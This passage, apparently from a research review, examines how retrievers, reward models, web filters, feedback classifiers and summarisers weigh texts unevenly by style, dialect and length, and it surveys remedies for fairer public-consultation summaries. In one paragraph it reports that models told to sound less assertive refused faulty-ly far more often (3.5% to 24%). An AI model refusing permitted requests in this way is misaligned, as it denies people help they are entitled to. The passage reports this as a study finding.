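The correction removed only about half of the bias on Covid-19 research. On scientific papers, it replaced a small preference for AI text with a larger one for human text. This suggests that perplexity is only part of the cause or that its effect varies between datasets, because otherwise the correction would have brought all three numbers close to zero. With the correction, most retrievers lost less than two points of accuracy, but one lost almost eight on Covid-19 research.

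Xion and Nejdl tested the explanation more directly. Wang and colleagues had measured perplexity with a separate language model, BERT, but a passage that is predictable to BERT may not be predictable to a given retriever. Xion and Nejdl instead attached the part of BERT that predicts words to each retriever, then checked whether the retriever gave the higher score to whichever version of a passage, human or AI, was more predictable to it. It did so about half the time or less, no better than guessing. For Contriever on scientific claims, the figure was 42.2% before training on MS MARCO and 46.1% afterwards, although by then the retriever favoured AI-written text.

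This is a serious problem for the perplexity explanation but does not disprove it. The attached part was built for the original BERT, and it may predict words poorly once further training has changed the rest of the model. If so, the perplexity figures would be partly noise, and agreement would fall towards 50% even if the explanation were right.

### Shortcuts learned from relevance labels

Huang and colleagues found the preference for AI-written text in all five retrievers trained mainly on relevance labels, and they attribute it to the labels. In MS MARCO, people marked which passages answered a query, and a retriever learns to score those above other passages. The marked passages tend to be clear, edited answers, while the rest of the collection is more mixed. Huang and colleagues found that marked passages were more predictable than the rest by 0.21 standard deviations and used slightly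 more specific words. AI-written passages differed from human ones in the same two ways, by 0.27 standard deviations for predictability. A retriever that learned to score polished text higher would therefore favour AI-written text, even if it had never seen any.

The mathematics of the training shows how this could happen. For a given query, the ideal score is the logarithm of how much more common a passage is among the right answers than among the wrong ones. That score splits into two parts:

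log [P(content | right) / P(content | wrong)] + log [P(style | content, right) / P(style | content, wrong)]

Suppose that, among passages with the same content, 60% of the right answers are polished but only 40% of the wrong ones are. The second part then adds log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, to a polished passage's score and subtracts the same amount from a rough one's. The retriever has learned to penalise rough writing, even though style doesn't affect whether the passage answers the query.

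To test this, Huang and colleagues trained several retrievers from BERT on the same queries and right answers, changing only the wrong answers. The table shows the lead of AI-written passages over human-written ones in share of the top five results, weighted toward higher ranks and averaged over 14 collections.

| Wrong answers used in training | Lead of AI-written text |
|---|---|
| Right answers to other queries | 2.3 points |
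| The same, plus a similar passage from the whole collection | 9.7 points |
| Only a similar passage from the whole collection | 10.9 points |
| A similar passage, but only from right answers to other queries | 2.3 points |

When the wrong answers were right answers to other queries, they were about as polished as the right ones, so style was little help in telling them apart. The bias grew when the wrong answers came from the whole collection. Those passages also resembled the right answers more closely, which made training harder, but the last row rules out that difficulty as the cause of the bias. In that row, the wrong answers were again chosen for their similarity but were all polished, and the lead was back at 2.3 points.

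This experiment also separates the effect of the labels from that of a preference inherited from language modelling. All the retrievers started from the same language model, so an inherited preference should have appeared in all of them to a similar degree.

Retrievers may still learn to reward predictability, but it is probably only one of several features they reward. Across about 57.6 million pairs of queries and passages, its correlation with the score was between −0.02 and −0.03, which explains at most about 0.1% of the variation. Huang and colleagues describe the labels as a plausible contributor to the bias, not its only cause. There are also exceptions to the averages in the table, such as Covid-19 research, where AI-written text still led by 15.8 points in the version with similar but polished wrong answers.

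Xion and Nejdl trained four retrievers on Google users' questions paired with Wikipedia passages, and all four came to favour human-written passages. But Huang and colleagues tested another retriever trained on questions from the same source and found that it favoured AI-written text on all 14 collections, by an average of 26.3 points.

One likely reason is that Xion and Nejdl's retrievers later searched the same collection they were trained on, so they may have favoured passages from their training. When the researchers trained Contriever on AI-written versions of the Wikipedia passages, its strong preference for human text turned into a preference for AI text. Relevance labels evidently don't push every retriever in the same direction, because the result depends on what the right and wrong answers look like.

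Neither team tested hurried public comments. Such a comment is probably less predictable than edited prose and looks less like a model answer, so under both explanations it should rank low. The argument about labels should also apply to other models that learn to tell preferred texts from rejected ones, including reward models, but Huang and colleagues tested it only on retrievers.

### Varieties that models learn less well

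Models might also handle some varieties of English badly because they have learned less about them. Yang looked for signs of this in AAL, starting with how models split text into tokens. A common word such as "building" may be a single token, while "buildin'" takes three. In matched tweets, AAL needed slightly more tokens than mainstream English, an average of 0.07 more per word. Appalachian and Chicano English also needed more tokens than mainstream American English, but Indian and Singaporean English needed fewer.

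Yang then made nine models read reasoning problems one character at a time, which removed the difference in how the words were split. If that difference had caused the models' lower accuracy on AAL, the gap should have narrowed. It narrowed in four models and widened in five. But the models had been trained on ordinary tokens, so the test can't show whether uneven splitting did harm during training.

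The models were also much worse at predicting AAL. The average gap in log perplexity was 0.56, which makes perplexity about 75% higher for AAL, since exp(0.56) is 1.75. The gap was similar in all nine models.

Yang next compared *gradients*, the changes that training on a text would make to a model's parameters. The similarity between the AAL and mainstream versions of the same problem averaged only 0.35, compared with 0.57 for two unrelated problems in mainstream English. Deleting 15% of the characters from a mainstream problem had about the same effect as changing the dialect.

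Yang's evidence does not establish the paper's conclusion that AAL is harder for models to learn from. A text that differs from what a model already knows should produce a different gradient, and the model may learn more from it for that reason. The unrelated problems also came from the same set of tests, so they shared a format as well as a dialect. Yang did not train any models and acknowledges that the study therefore cannot show when in training the disparities arise.

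Rewriting the reasoning problems in AAL lowered the models' accuracy by 3.1 points, while adding typing noise or translating the problems into other languages lowered it by at most 1.2 points. Yet AAL made the models only slightly less certain of the next token than typing noise did, so unpredictability alone does not explain the loss. The models may have misread the dialect's grammar, or the rewriting may have made some problems ambiguous. Having AAL speakers solve both versions would help show which.

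Yang also found that a simple classifier could identify a text's dialect with at least 99% accuracy from the internal state of a model that had just processed it. A model would need this information to judge writers by their dialect, but the finding does not show that models use it.

### Short summaries and unusual texts

A summary can leave people out simply because it is short, without any bias against their style. Early summarisers were designed to favour typical sentences. MEAD, described in *Centroid-based summarization of multiple documents*, identified the words most characteristic of a set of articles, scored sentences partly by how many of those words they contained, and kept a fixed share, such as 10 sentences out of 50. *LexRank* (2011) likewise treats summarising as a search for the most central sentences. Language models follow no such explicit rule. But according to *Faithful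 Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026), many summarisers still favour views that occur often, which can push out rarer ones.

Summarizing many answers mainly risks leaving out people who say something unusual. One answer in *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* came from a person who used AI to help ferment kombucha. A short summary of 1,000 answers about AI would probably omit this however well the person wrote, and few readers would call that unfair. A common complaint, though, should be included even if some people express it in slang, because others will have made the same point.

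It could also work against an unusual style if style moves a text away from the centre of a collection. Icard, Zve and colleagues (2025), in *Embedding Style Beyond Topics*, tested whether it does, using two French literary works in the original and in English translation. Raymond Queneau's *Exercices de style* tells one story about a bus journey in many styles, and Félix Fénéon's *Nouvelles en trois lignes* reports many different events in one style. The researchers measured how widely the embeddings of 73 texts from each work were spread. In English, the embeddings of Fénéon's texts, which vary in subject, were more spread out than those of Queneau's, which vary in style, in 11 of 12 embedding models.

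The effect of style itself was less clear. When GPT-4o rewrote Fénéon's reports in Queneau's styles, the reports spread out in all 12 models. Rewriting Queneau's stories in Fénéon's single style should have drawn them together, but they moved further apart in seven of the English models. The instructions for those English rewrites limited them to fewer than 30 words, so length may have affected the result. Unusual style can evidently move a text away from the centre, but not reliably, and subject usually matters more. This fits the Canadian audit, in which opinion affected coverage far more than brevity did.

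Varying the length of a summary would help show whether a model leaves out unusual texts for lack of space or because of a bias against their style. If space is the problem, a longer summary should include more of them. If the model discounts informal writing, a longer summary should still leave out informal versions of a point more often than formal ones.

Models may also favour common arguments when space is not limited. *Argument Collapse* (2026) compared essays by people and by models on questions from *New York Times* and *Boston Review* debates. The models' essays converged on fewer main arguments, and automatic evaluators gave higher marks to arguments that many essays shared than to unique ones. Shared arguments may sometimes deserve the higher marks. But an evaluator that scored this way would put unusual comments at a disadvantage even if it read every comment in full.

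### How small penalties become large losses

Suppose two equally large groups send in comments of equal quality. Their content scores follow the same bell curve, with a standard deviation of 1, but a model takes 0.3 off every comment from one group because of its style. That is close to the brevity penalty in the Canadian audit. An official then reads only the top 5% of all comments. The cut-off t is the solution of

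½ × [1 − Φ(t)] + ½ × [1 − Φ(t + 0.3)] = 0.05

where Φ(t) is the share of the bell curve below t. This gives a cut-off of about 1.51. A comment from the penalised group needs a content score of 1.81 to reach it, and only 3.5% do, compared with 6.5% from the other group. The penalised group therefore gets about 35% of the places instead of 50%.

The loss grows as the selection becomes stricter:

| Comments selected | Chance of selection, penalised group | Chance of selection, other group | Penalised group's share of places |
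|---|---|---|---|
| Top 50% | 44.0% | 56.0% | 44% |
| Top 20% | 15.8% | 24.2% | 40% |
| Top 5% | 3.5% | 6.5% | 35% |
| Top 1% | 0.6% | 1.4% | 31% |

A bell curve thins out quickly towards its end, so the same penalty removes a larger fraction of the comments that would otherwise have passed when the cut-off is high. A penalty of only 0.1 would leave the group with 45% of the places in the top 5%. Random errors in the scores would reduce the effect, because they sometimes lift a penalised comment above the cut-off. If the errors varied as much as the content scores do, a penalty of 0.3 would leave the group with about 39% of the places.

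When two comments have equally good content, the penalised one always loses, whether the penalty is 0.3 or 0.0001. GPT-4o-mini came close to this when it chose the assertive answer in 1,276 of 1,280 pairs in which both answers were correct. If a model instead compares one randomly chosen comment from each group, the penalised comment still wins about 42% of the time with a penalty of 0.3, because its content is often better.

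Suppose 200 people in a consultation make the same point equally well, half of them informally, and a model quotes the five highest-scoring comments. If the model doesn't penalize informal style and breaks ties at random, two or three of the five would usually be informal, but if it lowers every informal comment's score by the same amount, however small, it would quote only formal ones.

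## Whose preferences reach the training data

When a rater picks the better of two chatbot answers, the developer records the choice but not how the rater writes. The rater's writing style therefore does not directly affect how much the choice counts. Writing style can still matter at other steps, such as when a filter chooses web pages for training or a model processes users' complaints. Researchers have measured effects of style at some of these steps, but they have not traced any of these effects to a finished chatbot that neglects what certain writers want.

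### What a label contains

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) reports that a typical record in the datasets outsiders can inspect holds a prompt, two answers and a note of which answer the rater preferred. The record often does not identify the rater. Suppose the three people who complained about cancelling by phone compared the same two chatbot answers and chose the same one. Their labels would be identical, although one of them writes formal paragraphs and another writes eight words in lower case.

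Some feedback from ordinary users can also be counted without interpreting their prose. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes training on the heart emojis that people attach to a chatbot's answers. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes training models to predict signals such as emoji reactions and requests for a new answer.

The low scores that some reward models give to answers in AAL therefore do not reduce the weight of AAL speakers' labels, but a writer's preferences could still get lost by other routes:

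| Route | What researchers have measured | What remains an inference |
|---|---|---|
| Filters on web text | Filters give the same text a higher score in the style of Wikipedia | Models serve the excluded writers worse as a result |
| Written feedback | A model reading feedback discarded hedged reactions and misread polite complaints | People who write this way have less influence on commercial chatbots |
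| Labels from AI judges | The judges respond to how answers are worded | Their labels displace the preferences of particular groups |
| Choice of prompts | People's backgrounds affect what they ask, and the subject affects which model they prefer | Developers drop prompts because of their style |
| Written principles | Nothing about style | Informal suggestions are more likely to disappear |

### Filters on web text

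Before a language model receives any feedback, it goes through pretraining, in which it learns from a huge collection of text, most of it from the web. Developers usually filter out pages they consider poor, and with good reason. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) found that German models did better when they trained several times on a small, high-quality collection than once on a larger, less filtered one. But many filters learned what counts as high quality from particular kinds of writing.

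In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the filter OpenAI described for GPT-3, a classifier trained to distinguish Wikipedia, books and pages popular on Reddit from random web pages. They ran it on articles from US high school newspapers. In 10,000 opinion pieces, doubling the length raised the filter's estimated probability that a piece was high quality by 9 percentage points, while using words such as "I" or "you" lowered it by 5. Subject mattered more, with articles about Donald Trump and the presidential election scoring 35 points higher than articles about food.

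Newspapers from richer, more urban and better-educated areas also scored higher, but each difference was modest. For example, where local home values were twice as high, scores were about one point higher. Reliable and unreliable news sites received similar scores, so the filter did not select for accuracy.

Filters do not always favour official prose. Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) ran a broader test in *AboutMe*, applying ten filters to pages from 10.3 million websites whose owners had described themselves. The filters generally kept a larger share of individuals' pages than of organisations', although the researchers had expected the opposite because organisations can afford editors. One set of rules removed 28.3% of organisations' pages and 25.9% of individuals'. The organisations' pages tended to be shorter and more repetitive.

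However, pages by people in less prestigious occupations scored slightly lower on several filters. Filters meant to keep only English text also tended to give low scores to English pages from Asia, sometimes because the pages mixed languages or contained unfamiliar names. One of these filters was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page associated with Eastern Asia as one associated with Northern Europe.

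*Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) compared web texts that a classifier had labelled as African American Language (AAL) with texts in mainstream English. Thirteen of 16 filters were more likely to remove the AAL texts. However, the labels were poor. In another web collection, AAL speakers found identifiable features of AAL in only 23% of the texts that the same classifier had labelled most confidently. Many of the rest were lists of search terms or of artists such as Lil Wayne. A good filter should remove such lists, so the result probably overstates how much the filters penalize dialect.

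The same problem affects estimates of how much AAL survives filtering. The classifier labelled about 0.03% of documents in FineWeb, a large web collection, as AAL, but only 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, the part that a filter for educational value kept. Song lyrics and lists of names may account for much of this thirtyfold drop. Deas and colleagues also gave the filters transcripts of AAL speakers' conversations, which most of the filters scored higher than tweets or lyrics. Without matching transcripts in mainstream English, however, we can't tell whether dialect still lowered the scores.

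The best evidence about style comes from rewriting texts while keeping their information. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a language model rewrite 100,000 web texts in the style of Wikipedia. Three current filters rated both versions for educational value from 0 to 5. Rewriting raised the average score by 0.3 to 0.4 points. Of the texts that originally scored two or lower, between 5% and 7% would pass a cut-off of three after rewriting.

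Most rejected texts therefore stayed rejected, but style alone may have decided the outcome for some. The rewriter may also have removed clutter or clarified the content, and Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz call their figures approximate. They attribute part of the problem to training such filters to copy a language model's ratings. For 100 texts chosen from those whose scores had changed most, human ratings averaged 0.77 points lower than the language model's.

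Strict filters tend to discard badly written pages even when their content is useful. The pipeline in *CuraWeb* (2026) removes any document that falls below a threshold on writing, coherence, completeness or safety, even if it scores well on the others. This step cut the collection from 34.2 billion documents to 23.2 billion. *From Data to Device* (2026) describes a less strict approach, in which a model rewrites German texts that nearly qualify. Rewriting can preserve what the writers said, but a model trained on the rewritten texts learns less about the writers' style.

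Removing a web page does not directly remove anyone's preference, because the page is not feedback on a chatbot. The harm would come later, if a model trained on little text in a dialect understood its speakers less well. Yang's finding that models predict AAL poorly fits this explanation but does not test it. A direct test would train two models on collections that differed only in how much AAL the filter let through, then ask AAL speakers to rate the answers.

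### Complaints written in a chat

People often use their next message to tell a chatbot what is wrong with an answer. That message is itself the feedback, so its style can directly affect how much weight the feedback gets. Another model usually classifies the message by whether it contains praise, a complaint or neither.

Three teams found very different amounts of feedback in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WildReward*, classified about 18% of follow-up messages as feedback. The counts in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) work out at about 38%. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled 34 conversations by hand and marked about nine in ten follow-ups as feedback. They counted rephrased requests and requests for more information as complaints. Much of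 the disagreement is therefore about definitions, but the definition determines whether a message becomes training data or is discarded.

Peng and colleagues told their classifier to choose "neutral" unless it had strong evidence of satisfaction or dissatisfaction. They then discarded the neutral messages, apart from about 12,000 that closely resembled praise elsewhere in the same conversation. In a sample they read, 86% of the neutral messages were unrelated new requests that held no feedback, and the other 14% were follow-up questions that might have held some. Those questions amount to about 11% of all follow-up messages, which is large compared with the 18% that counted as feedback. A complaint such as "hmm, not sure about that" is weaker evidence of dissatisfaction than "wrong", so the rule probably discards it more often.

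Classifiers also miss feedback that people can see. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini detected only 36% of the feedback they had marked by hand. Newer models should do better, but developers have already used classifiers like this to build datasets.

*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) provides the most direct evidence about wording. A small language model practised online shopping each day and trained each night on the attempts its customers seemed to approve of. A separate model read the customers' reactions and gave "Perfect, exactly what I needed" full weight, gave "Ok, that works" half weight, and ignored "hmm" and "I guess that'll do". Two equally satisfied customers could therefore have affected training differently because one was less effusive.

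Kongsilp ignored vague reactions because an earlier version of the reader scored polite resignation as approval. After the shopping model failed to buy anything, one customer wrote, "thank you so much for trying to help me!" and left. The reader gave this message the top score. In three of five runs, the shopping model was trained on such wrong scores on the first night, and its test score fell to between 0 and 3 out of 100. The other two runs reached 55 and 57.

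A stricter reader, which first checked whether the customer had given a clear verdict, mistook only 1.0% of polite complaints and resigned reactions for approval, down from 15.8%. But it also recognised fewer plain acceptances, 59% compared with 70%. Four of its five runs scored between 53 and 60 after two weeks, then fell to between 9 and 22 by day 60. Kongsilp attributes this decline to a shortage of lessons, which may have resulted from ignoring unclear feedback.

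Polite people are especially at risk of having their complaints read as approval. The larger model used to train the stricter reader classified half of its own examples of polite dissatisfaction as approval. A complaint misread in this way does more harm than an ignored one, because it rewards the behaviour the person disliked. The customers in these experiments were simulated and the models were small, so the error rates may not apply to commercial systems. Some of the difference in weight is also appropriate, because "I guess that'll do" expresses less satisfaction than "perfect".

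Even a complaint that the reader understands has to pass further checks. Jin and colleagues kept only users with enough conversation history and meaningful feedback. A model then rewrote the answers these users had complained about, and the researchers dropped any rewrite that a reward model scored below the original. Such a check can work against the user. In an experiment by Liu and colleagues, a stronger model wrote two new answers, one using the complaint and one from scratch. The answer that used the complaint scored higher in 48% of comparisons when the reward model was given the complaint, but in only 19% when it was not. Jin and colleagues reduced this risk by giving their reward model a summary of each user's preferences, although such a summary can't contain much about someone who writes little.

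Developers cannot simply keep all user feedback, because users sometimes praise a chatbot for helping with something harmful or complain when it rightly refuses. Peng and colleagues corrected about 572 unjustified complaints about refusals, roughly 0.3% of their final dataset. Without this correction, their smaller reward model's accuracy on prompts that called for a refusal fell from 90.4% to 28.5%. A few hundred messages can evidently have a large effect, so losing that many from people who write in an unusual way might matter too. Peng and colleagues also found that the same amount of feedback produced better reward models when it came from ten times as many users.

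### Labels from AI judges

Developers can also have a model, called a judge, choose between two answers and then train on its choices. No person's preference enters the data at this step, so the judge's preference for certain wording matters more. The judges in earlier experiments usually favoured confident answers, but this does not hold for every judge or task.

*Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examined labels that GPT-4V had given to answers about images. Among pairs of similar length, the preferred answers contained 1.48 times as many hedges as the rejected ones, and 1.85 times as many phrases like "appears to be". The more cautious answers may also have been more accurate, but in a separate test, judges could favour longer and more hedged answers even when the description of the image stayed the same. A developer who assumed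 that AI labels always favour confident answers could adjust this dataset in the wrong direction.

### Who asks and who rates

A label records only a rater's choice, so the main question is who the raters are. The first raters came from a narrow range of people. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that Anthropic's raters were mostly white crowdworkers, and that OpenAI selected raters for GPT-3 who tended to agree with one another. Selecting for agreement makes labels more consistent, but it can also exclude people with unusual preferences.

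For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited a wider group of 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, who wrote their own prompts and rated answers from 21 models. The participants were still disproportionately white, Western and educated, and all of them used English.

The raters' backgrounds had some effect on what they asked about. For example, older people asked more about travel and elections, and women asked more about gender than men did. The subject also affected which models did well. One model, Zephyr-7B, ranked high in conversations about controversial topics but not when people could ask about anything. A developer who removed controversial prompts could therefore choose a different model, even if they kept every rater. These results concern the subjects of prompts and do not show that spelling or informality causes prompts to be removed.

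Kirk and colleagues also tested how much the choice of raters matters by letting randomly drawn groups choose their favourite model, then checking how the rest of the population had rated it. Smaller groups were more likely to choose a model that other people liked less. When 100 white Americans chose, the average result for the whole US sample tended to be better than when 100 representative Americans chose, but the result was worse for people who were not white. The experiment only selected among finished models, so the same groups could have a larger or smaller effect on training.

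Demographic groups do not always disagree. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), 550 people chose how to act in everyday scenarios, and the groups favoured particular traits at similar rates. Recruiting a wider range of people may make little difference on questions like these, but much more on the controversial topics that PRISM encouraged.

Developers can also remove raters from the data after collecting their answers. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed raters who gave highly inconsistent answers, which reversed the majority's judgement about harm for 18.6% of prompts. Some of those raters may have been careless and others undecided, so a developer who removes them all may discard evidence of real uncertainty along with careless answers.

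Raters are also limited by the answers they are offered. *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) argues that existing ways of collecting labels cannot capture certain preferences. This could include preferences about style. For example, if a chatbot offers two formal answers, a rater who wants a casual one cannot show that by choosing between them.

PRISM asked participants to describe in their own words how an AI model should behave. Developers can train a model to follow written principles, so these descriptions could influence it without any labels. But someone would first have to reduce 1,500 descriptions to a short list, and a model used for this could lose brief or unusual suggestions, as it might in a public consultation. A vote on ready-made principles would give every participant's choice equal weight, although writing style could still influence which principles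 reached the ballot.

### Raters who prefer confident answers

Human raters also respond to style in the answers they judge. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), researchers instructed models to sound more or less assertive and had crowdworkers check the answers for errors. The crowdworkers trusted assertive answers more and missed more factual errors in them. Asking for less assertive answers also raised the rate of faulty refusals from 3.5% to 24%. That could explain why crowdworkers disliked some of the less assertive answers, but it doesn't explain why they missed more errors in the assertive ones.

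Later work suggests that a hedge's effect depends on how it is worded. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) summarises an experiment with AI search answers in which first-person hedges made people less confident in the answer and less willing to act on it, but made their own answers more accurate. Impersonal hedges had no significant effect on confidence or willingness to act. Raters who reward whichever answer inspires more confidence could therefore vote against wording that would make their own answers more accurate.

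In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration*, hedges on an AI system's mistakes helped people reject those mistakes. This does not mean that people would prefer a hedged answer when asked to compare two.

These findings suggest another possible explanation for reward models that favour assertive answers, that they accurately reproduce their raters' preferences. In that case, training a reward model to predict the labels better would not remove the bias, because the bias is in the labels.

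Feedback from real conversations might be less biased toward superficial features such as style and length. Peng and colleagues trained reward models on such feedback, and the larger one scored 69.7% on a test designed to expose reliance on those features, compared with 62.8% for the best of eight conventional reward models. They suggest that users complain when a long answer turns out to be wrong. A rater who only glances at two answers may not notice the error.

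### How pooling removes a minority's preference

Even if every label counts equally, training can leave a minority with nothing it wanted. Suppose 80% of raters choose an assertive answer over a hedged one 70% of the time, and the other 20% choose it only 30% of the time. If all of them supply the same number of labels, the pooled rate is

0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62

Reward models usually learn by the formula given earlier, which Peng and colleagues call the Bradley-Terry model. For a pooled rate of 62%, it gives a difference in score of

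r(assertive) − r(hedged) = ln(0.62 / 0.38) ≈ 0.49

A chatbot trained only to maximise this reward always answers assertively. The majority then gets the style it prefers in 70% of cases, and the minority does in 30%. If the chatbot could give each group the style it usually prefers, both figures would be 70%.

The minority's labels affected the difference between the two answers' scores in the reward model. Without them, it would have been ln(0.7 / 0.3), or about 0.85. But the labels did not change which answer scored higher, so they had no effect on the chatbot's behaviour. Even if the minority had chosen the hedged answer every time, the pooled rate for the assertive answer would have been 56%, and the chatbot would still always have answered assertively.

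In practice, developers also limit how far training moves the chatbot from its original behaviour, and β sets the strength of that limit. If the chatbot was equally likely to give either answer before training, β = 1 makes it assertive 62% of the time, which matches the pooled labels, while β = 0.1 makes it assertive more than 99% of the time. The same labels can therefore preserve a minority's preference or almost eliminate it, depending on the value of β, which raters don't see.

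Discarding feedback makes the imbalance worse. If the developer loses half of the minority's labels, the pooled rate rises to about 66% and the difference in reward rises to 0.64. But a chatbot that only maximises reward would be assertive every time even with all the labels, so recovering the lost ones would not change its answers.

The 20% in the example might be people who hedge in their own writing, but how people write is a poor guide to what they want to read. AAL speakers in a study cited by Mire and colleagues trusted a chatbot less when it used AAL. Jin and colleagues used a model to infer the preferences of 5,000 WildChat users, and it classified 84.5% as wanting serious, formal answers and only 4.9% as wanting casual ones. A developer who recovered every informal complaint might find that most of the people who wrote them wanted formal answers.

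## Trials of remedies

Researchers have tried to make AI systems treat writers more evenly by choosing which texts a model reads, checking what it leaves out, retraining it and rewriting the texts. Some of these methods worked as intended, for example by giving two groups equal space in a summary. But no trial has yet shown that a remedy gives short, informal or dialect comments fair weight in a real consultation. Rewriting every text in one style would remove many of the cues a model could penalise, but it can also change what people said.

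### Choosing a balanced set of texts

One approach is to give the model a small, representative selection of the texts instead of all of them. Marozzo and Iannicelli (2026), in *Large Language Models for Token-Efficient and Semantic-Preserving Opinion Summarization*, tested this on product reviews, hotel reviews and posts about the 2024 US election. Their software labelled each text by sentiment, topic and emotion. It then picked a subset in which each label was about as common as in the full collection, and GPT-5 summarised the subset.

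The table shows average results for 20 texts. The topic score is higher when the subset covers more of the full collection's topics and introduces fewer others. The similarity score compares the summary with one that GPT-5 wrote from all the texts.

| Selection method | Topic score | Similarity to full summary | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.57 | 0.77 | 1,120 |
| Knapsack | 0.67 | 0.85 | 1,479 |
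| KDE | 0.68 | 0.87 | 1,526 |

Both balanced methods did better than random selection and used about 97.5% fewer tokens than the full collections. KDE was slightly more accurate but much slower. However, the scores are based on using GPT-5's summary of the full collections as the ideal. If that summary left out informal writers, a subset that also left them out could still score well.

The way Knapsack chooses texts could also put some people at a disadvantage. It starts with the texts it considers most relevant and adds each one unless a label has filled its quota:

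quota = round(number of texts to select × label's share of the collection)

With 20 places, a topic that makes up less than 2.5% of the collection has a quota of zero, so Knapsack cannot select any text mainly about that topic. In a consultation with 10,000 responses, this could exclude a concern raised by 200 people.

Relevance depends on how often a text uses the collection's main topic words, with no adjustment for length, so longer texts tend to score higher. The Amazon reviews that the balanced methods selected were on average 51% to 69% longer than randomly chosen ones, and the election posts were 34% to 38% longer. A consultation that used these methods could therefore put short submissions at a disadvantage before the model read anything.

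Length or formality could also be balanced, but Marozzo and Iannicelli did not test this. Their results suggest that each would need its own label, because balancing one feature does not balance the others. When they balanced only sentiment, the topic score was 0.56, no better than random choice.

Bagheri Nezhad, Bandyapadhyay and Agrawal (2024), in *Fair Summarization*, balanced the summary itself. They used tweets on 25 topics that earlier researchers had labelled as White-aligned, Hispanic or African American. For each pair of groups, a program had to choose six tweets from 60, half of them from each group. The researchers measured balance as

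balance = 1 − (tweets from the larger group − tweets from the smaller group) / 6

where "larger" and "smaller" refer to the groups' shares of the summary. A summary with three tweets from each group scores 1, and one with four from one group and two from the other scores 0.67.

FairExtract matches each tweet with a similar one from the other group, sorts the pairs into three clusters and takes the most central pair from each. FairGPT tells GPT-3.5 to choose three tweets from each group, then checks the result and tries again if the numbers are unequal. It needed an average of 1.6 repetitions. The table compares these methods with simpler ones on two automatic measures of summary quality.

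| Method | Balance | Quality (SUPERT) | Quality (UniEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.732 | 0.525 | 0.391 |
| Random choice, three from each group | 1.000 | 0.526 | 0.386 |
| FairExtract | 1.000 | 0.530 | 0.411 |
| GPT-3.5 without the fairness rule | 0.698 | 0.668 | 0.434 |
| FairGPT | 1.000 | 0.644 | 0.418 |

Requiring equal numbers of tweets from each group lowered GPT-3.5's score on each quality measure by about 4%, although no people rated the summaries. It is unclear whether GPT-3.5 was biased without this fairness rule. Choosing six tweets at random from two groups of 30 would give an expected balance of 0.70, almost exactly what GPT-3.5 scored without the rule. The balance measure also ignores which group had more tweets chosen, so it cannot show whether GPT-3.5 tended to leave out dialect.

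Selecting equal numbers of tweets from each group also does not guarantee that styles are treated equally. One tweet with the African American label begins "I mean I'm from Chicago" and contains no obvious dialect. A program could fill that group's places with such tweets and still score 1. Both methods require information about each writer's group, which a consultation usually would not have. Keswani and Celis's correction does not need this information, but its results were uneven.

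### Tracing topics to submissions

Another remedy is to make the system quote its evidence. *Traceable by Design* describes a system that its developers applied to the EU's consultation on the Digital Fairness Act, where most responses were short web-form entries. GPT-5 nano listed the topics in each response and had to copy at least one exact quotation for each topic. It produced 15,368 topic labels and 20,951 quotations, and 99.1% of the quotations matched the source. The instructions forbid correcting or shortening a quotation, so officials see people's own spelling and slang.

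Tracing can confirm that a point came from someone, but it doesn't show whose points are missing. The European system partly addresses this by letting officials open any submission and see what the model extracted. Its dashboard lists 4,324 submissions but gives topics for only 4,187, so an official could read the other 137 to check whether the model had missed short or unusual comments.

The system treats short responses differently from long ones. Before the model reads a PDF attachment, a filter scores each paragraph:

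score = 0.55 × length + 0.45 × letters − 0.35 × digits

Each component runs from 0 to 1, and the usual pass mark is 0.50. Even a paragraph entirely of letters fails if its length component is below about 0.09. A fallback rule lets some low-scoring paragraphs through when a document is short, but the developers acknowledge that the filter works poorly on short, formulaic statements that are substantive. Web-form responses skip the filter, but an agency that applied it to every response could lose some of the shortest ones.

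The model could also propose topics that were not on the official list. It produced 1,458 new labels, which the developers merged into 224. These included age verification and censorship by payment companies, which a fixed list would have missed. Merging similar labels makes the results easier to read, but it could hide an unusual complaint inside a common one. The high match rate shows only that the quotations are genuine, and the developers have not yet systematically evaluated the quality of the topics.

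### Checking coverage person by person

Mahajan's audit tool, the Co-creation Provenance Lab, lets an official upload the responses and a draft summary, then shows which people have low coverage scores and which concepts are missing. The official can then edit the summary and run the audit again. The tool can also create pages where respondents check whether the summary represents what they wrote.

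Mahajan did not publish a revised summary, so there is no evidence yet that the tool leads to better summaries. Its scores could also mislead an official. The cut-off for exclusion moves with the average score, so a better draft might leave as many people below the cut-off as before. Keeping the first draft's cut-off for later drafts would avoid this problem.

Scores might also rise because the wording changed rather than because representation improved. Since random responses outscored the official summaries, an official could probably raise the average score by replacing policy prose with a few quotations. A better test would show respondents both versions, without saying which was revised, and ask how well each represented them. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* collected ratings of this kind, so the test is practical.

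### Comparing several models

An agency could also run several models on the same comments and have people read those on which the models disagree. In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) tried this with 1,260 comments on a US rule about what shops must stock to accept federal food benefits. Four models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral identified each comment's position and main argument.

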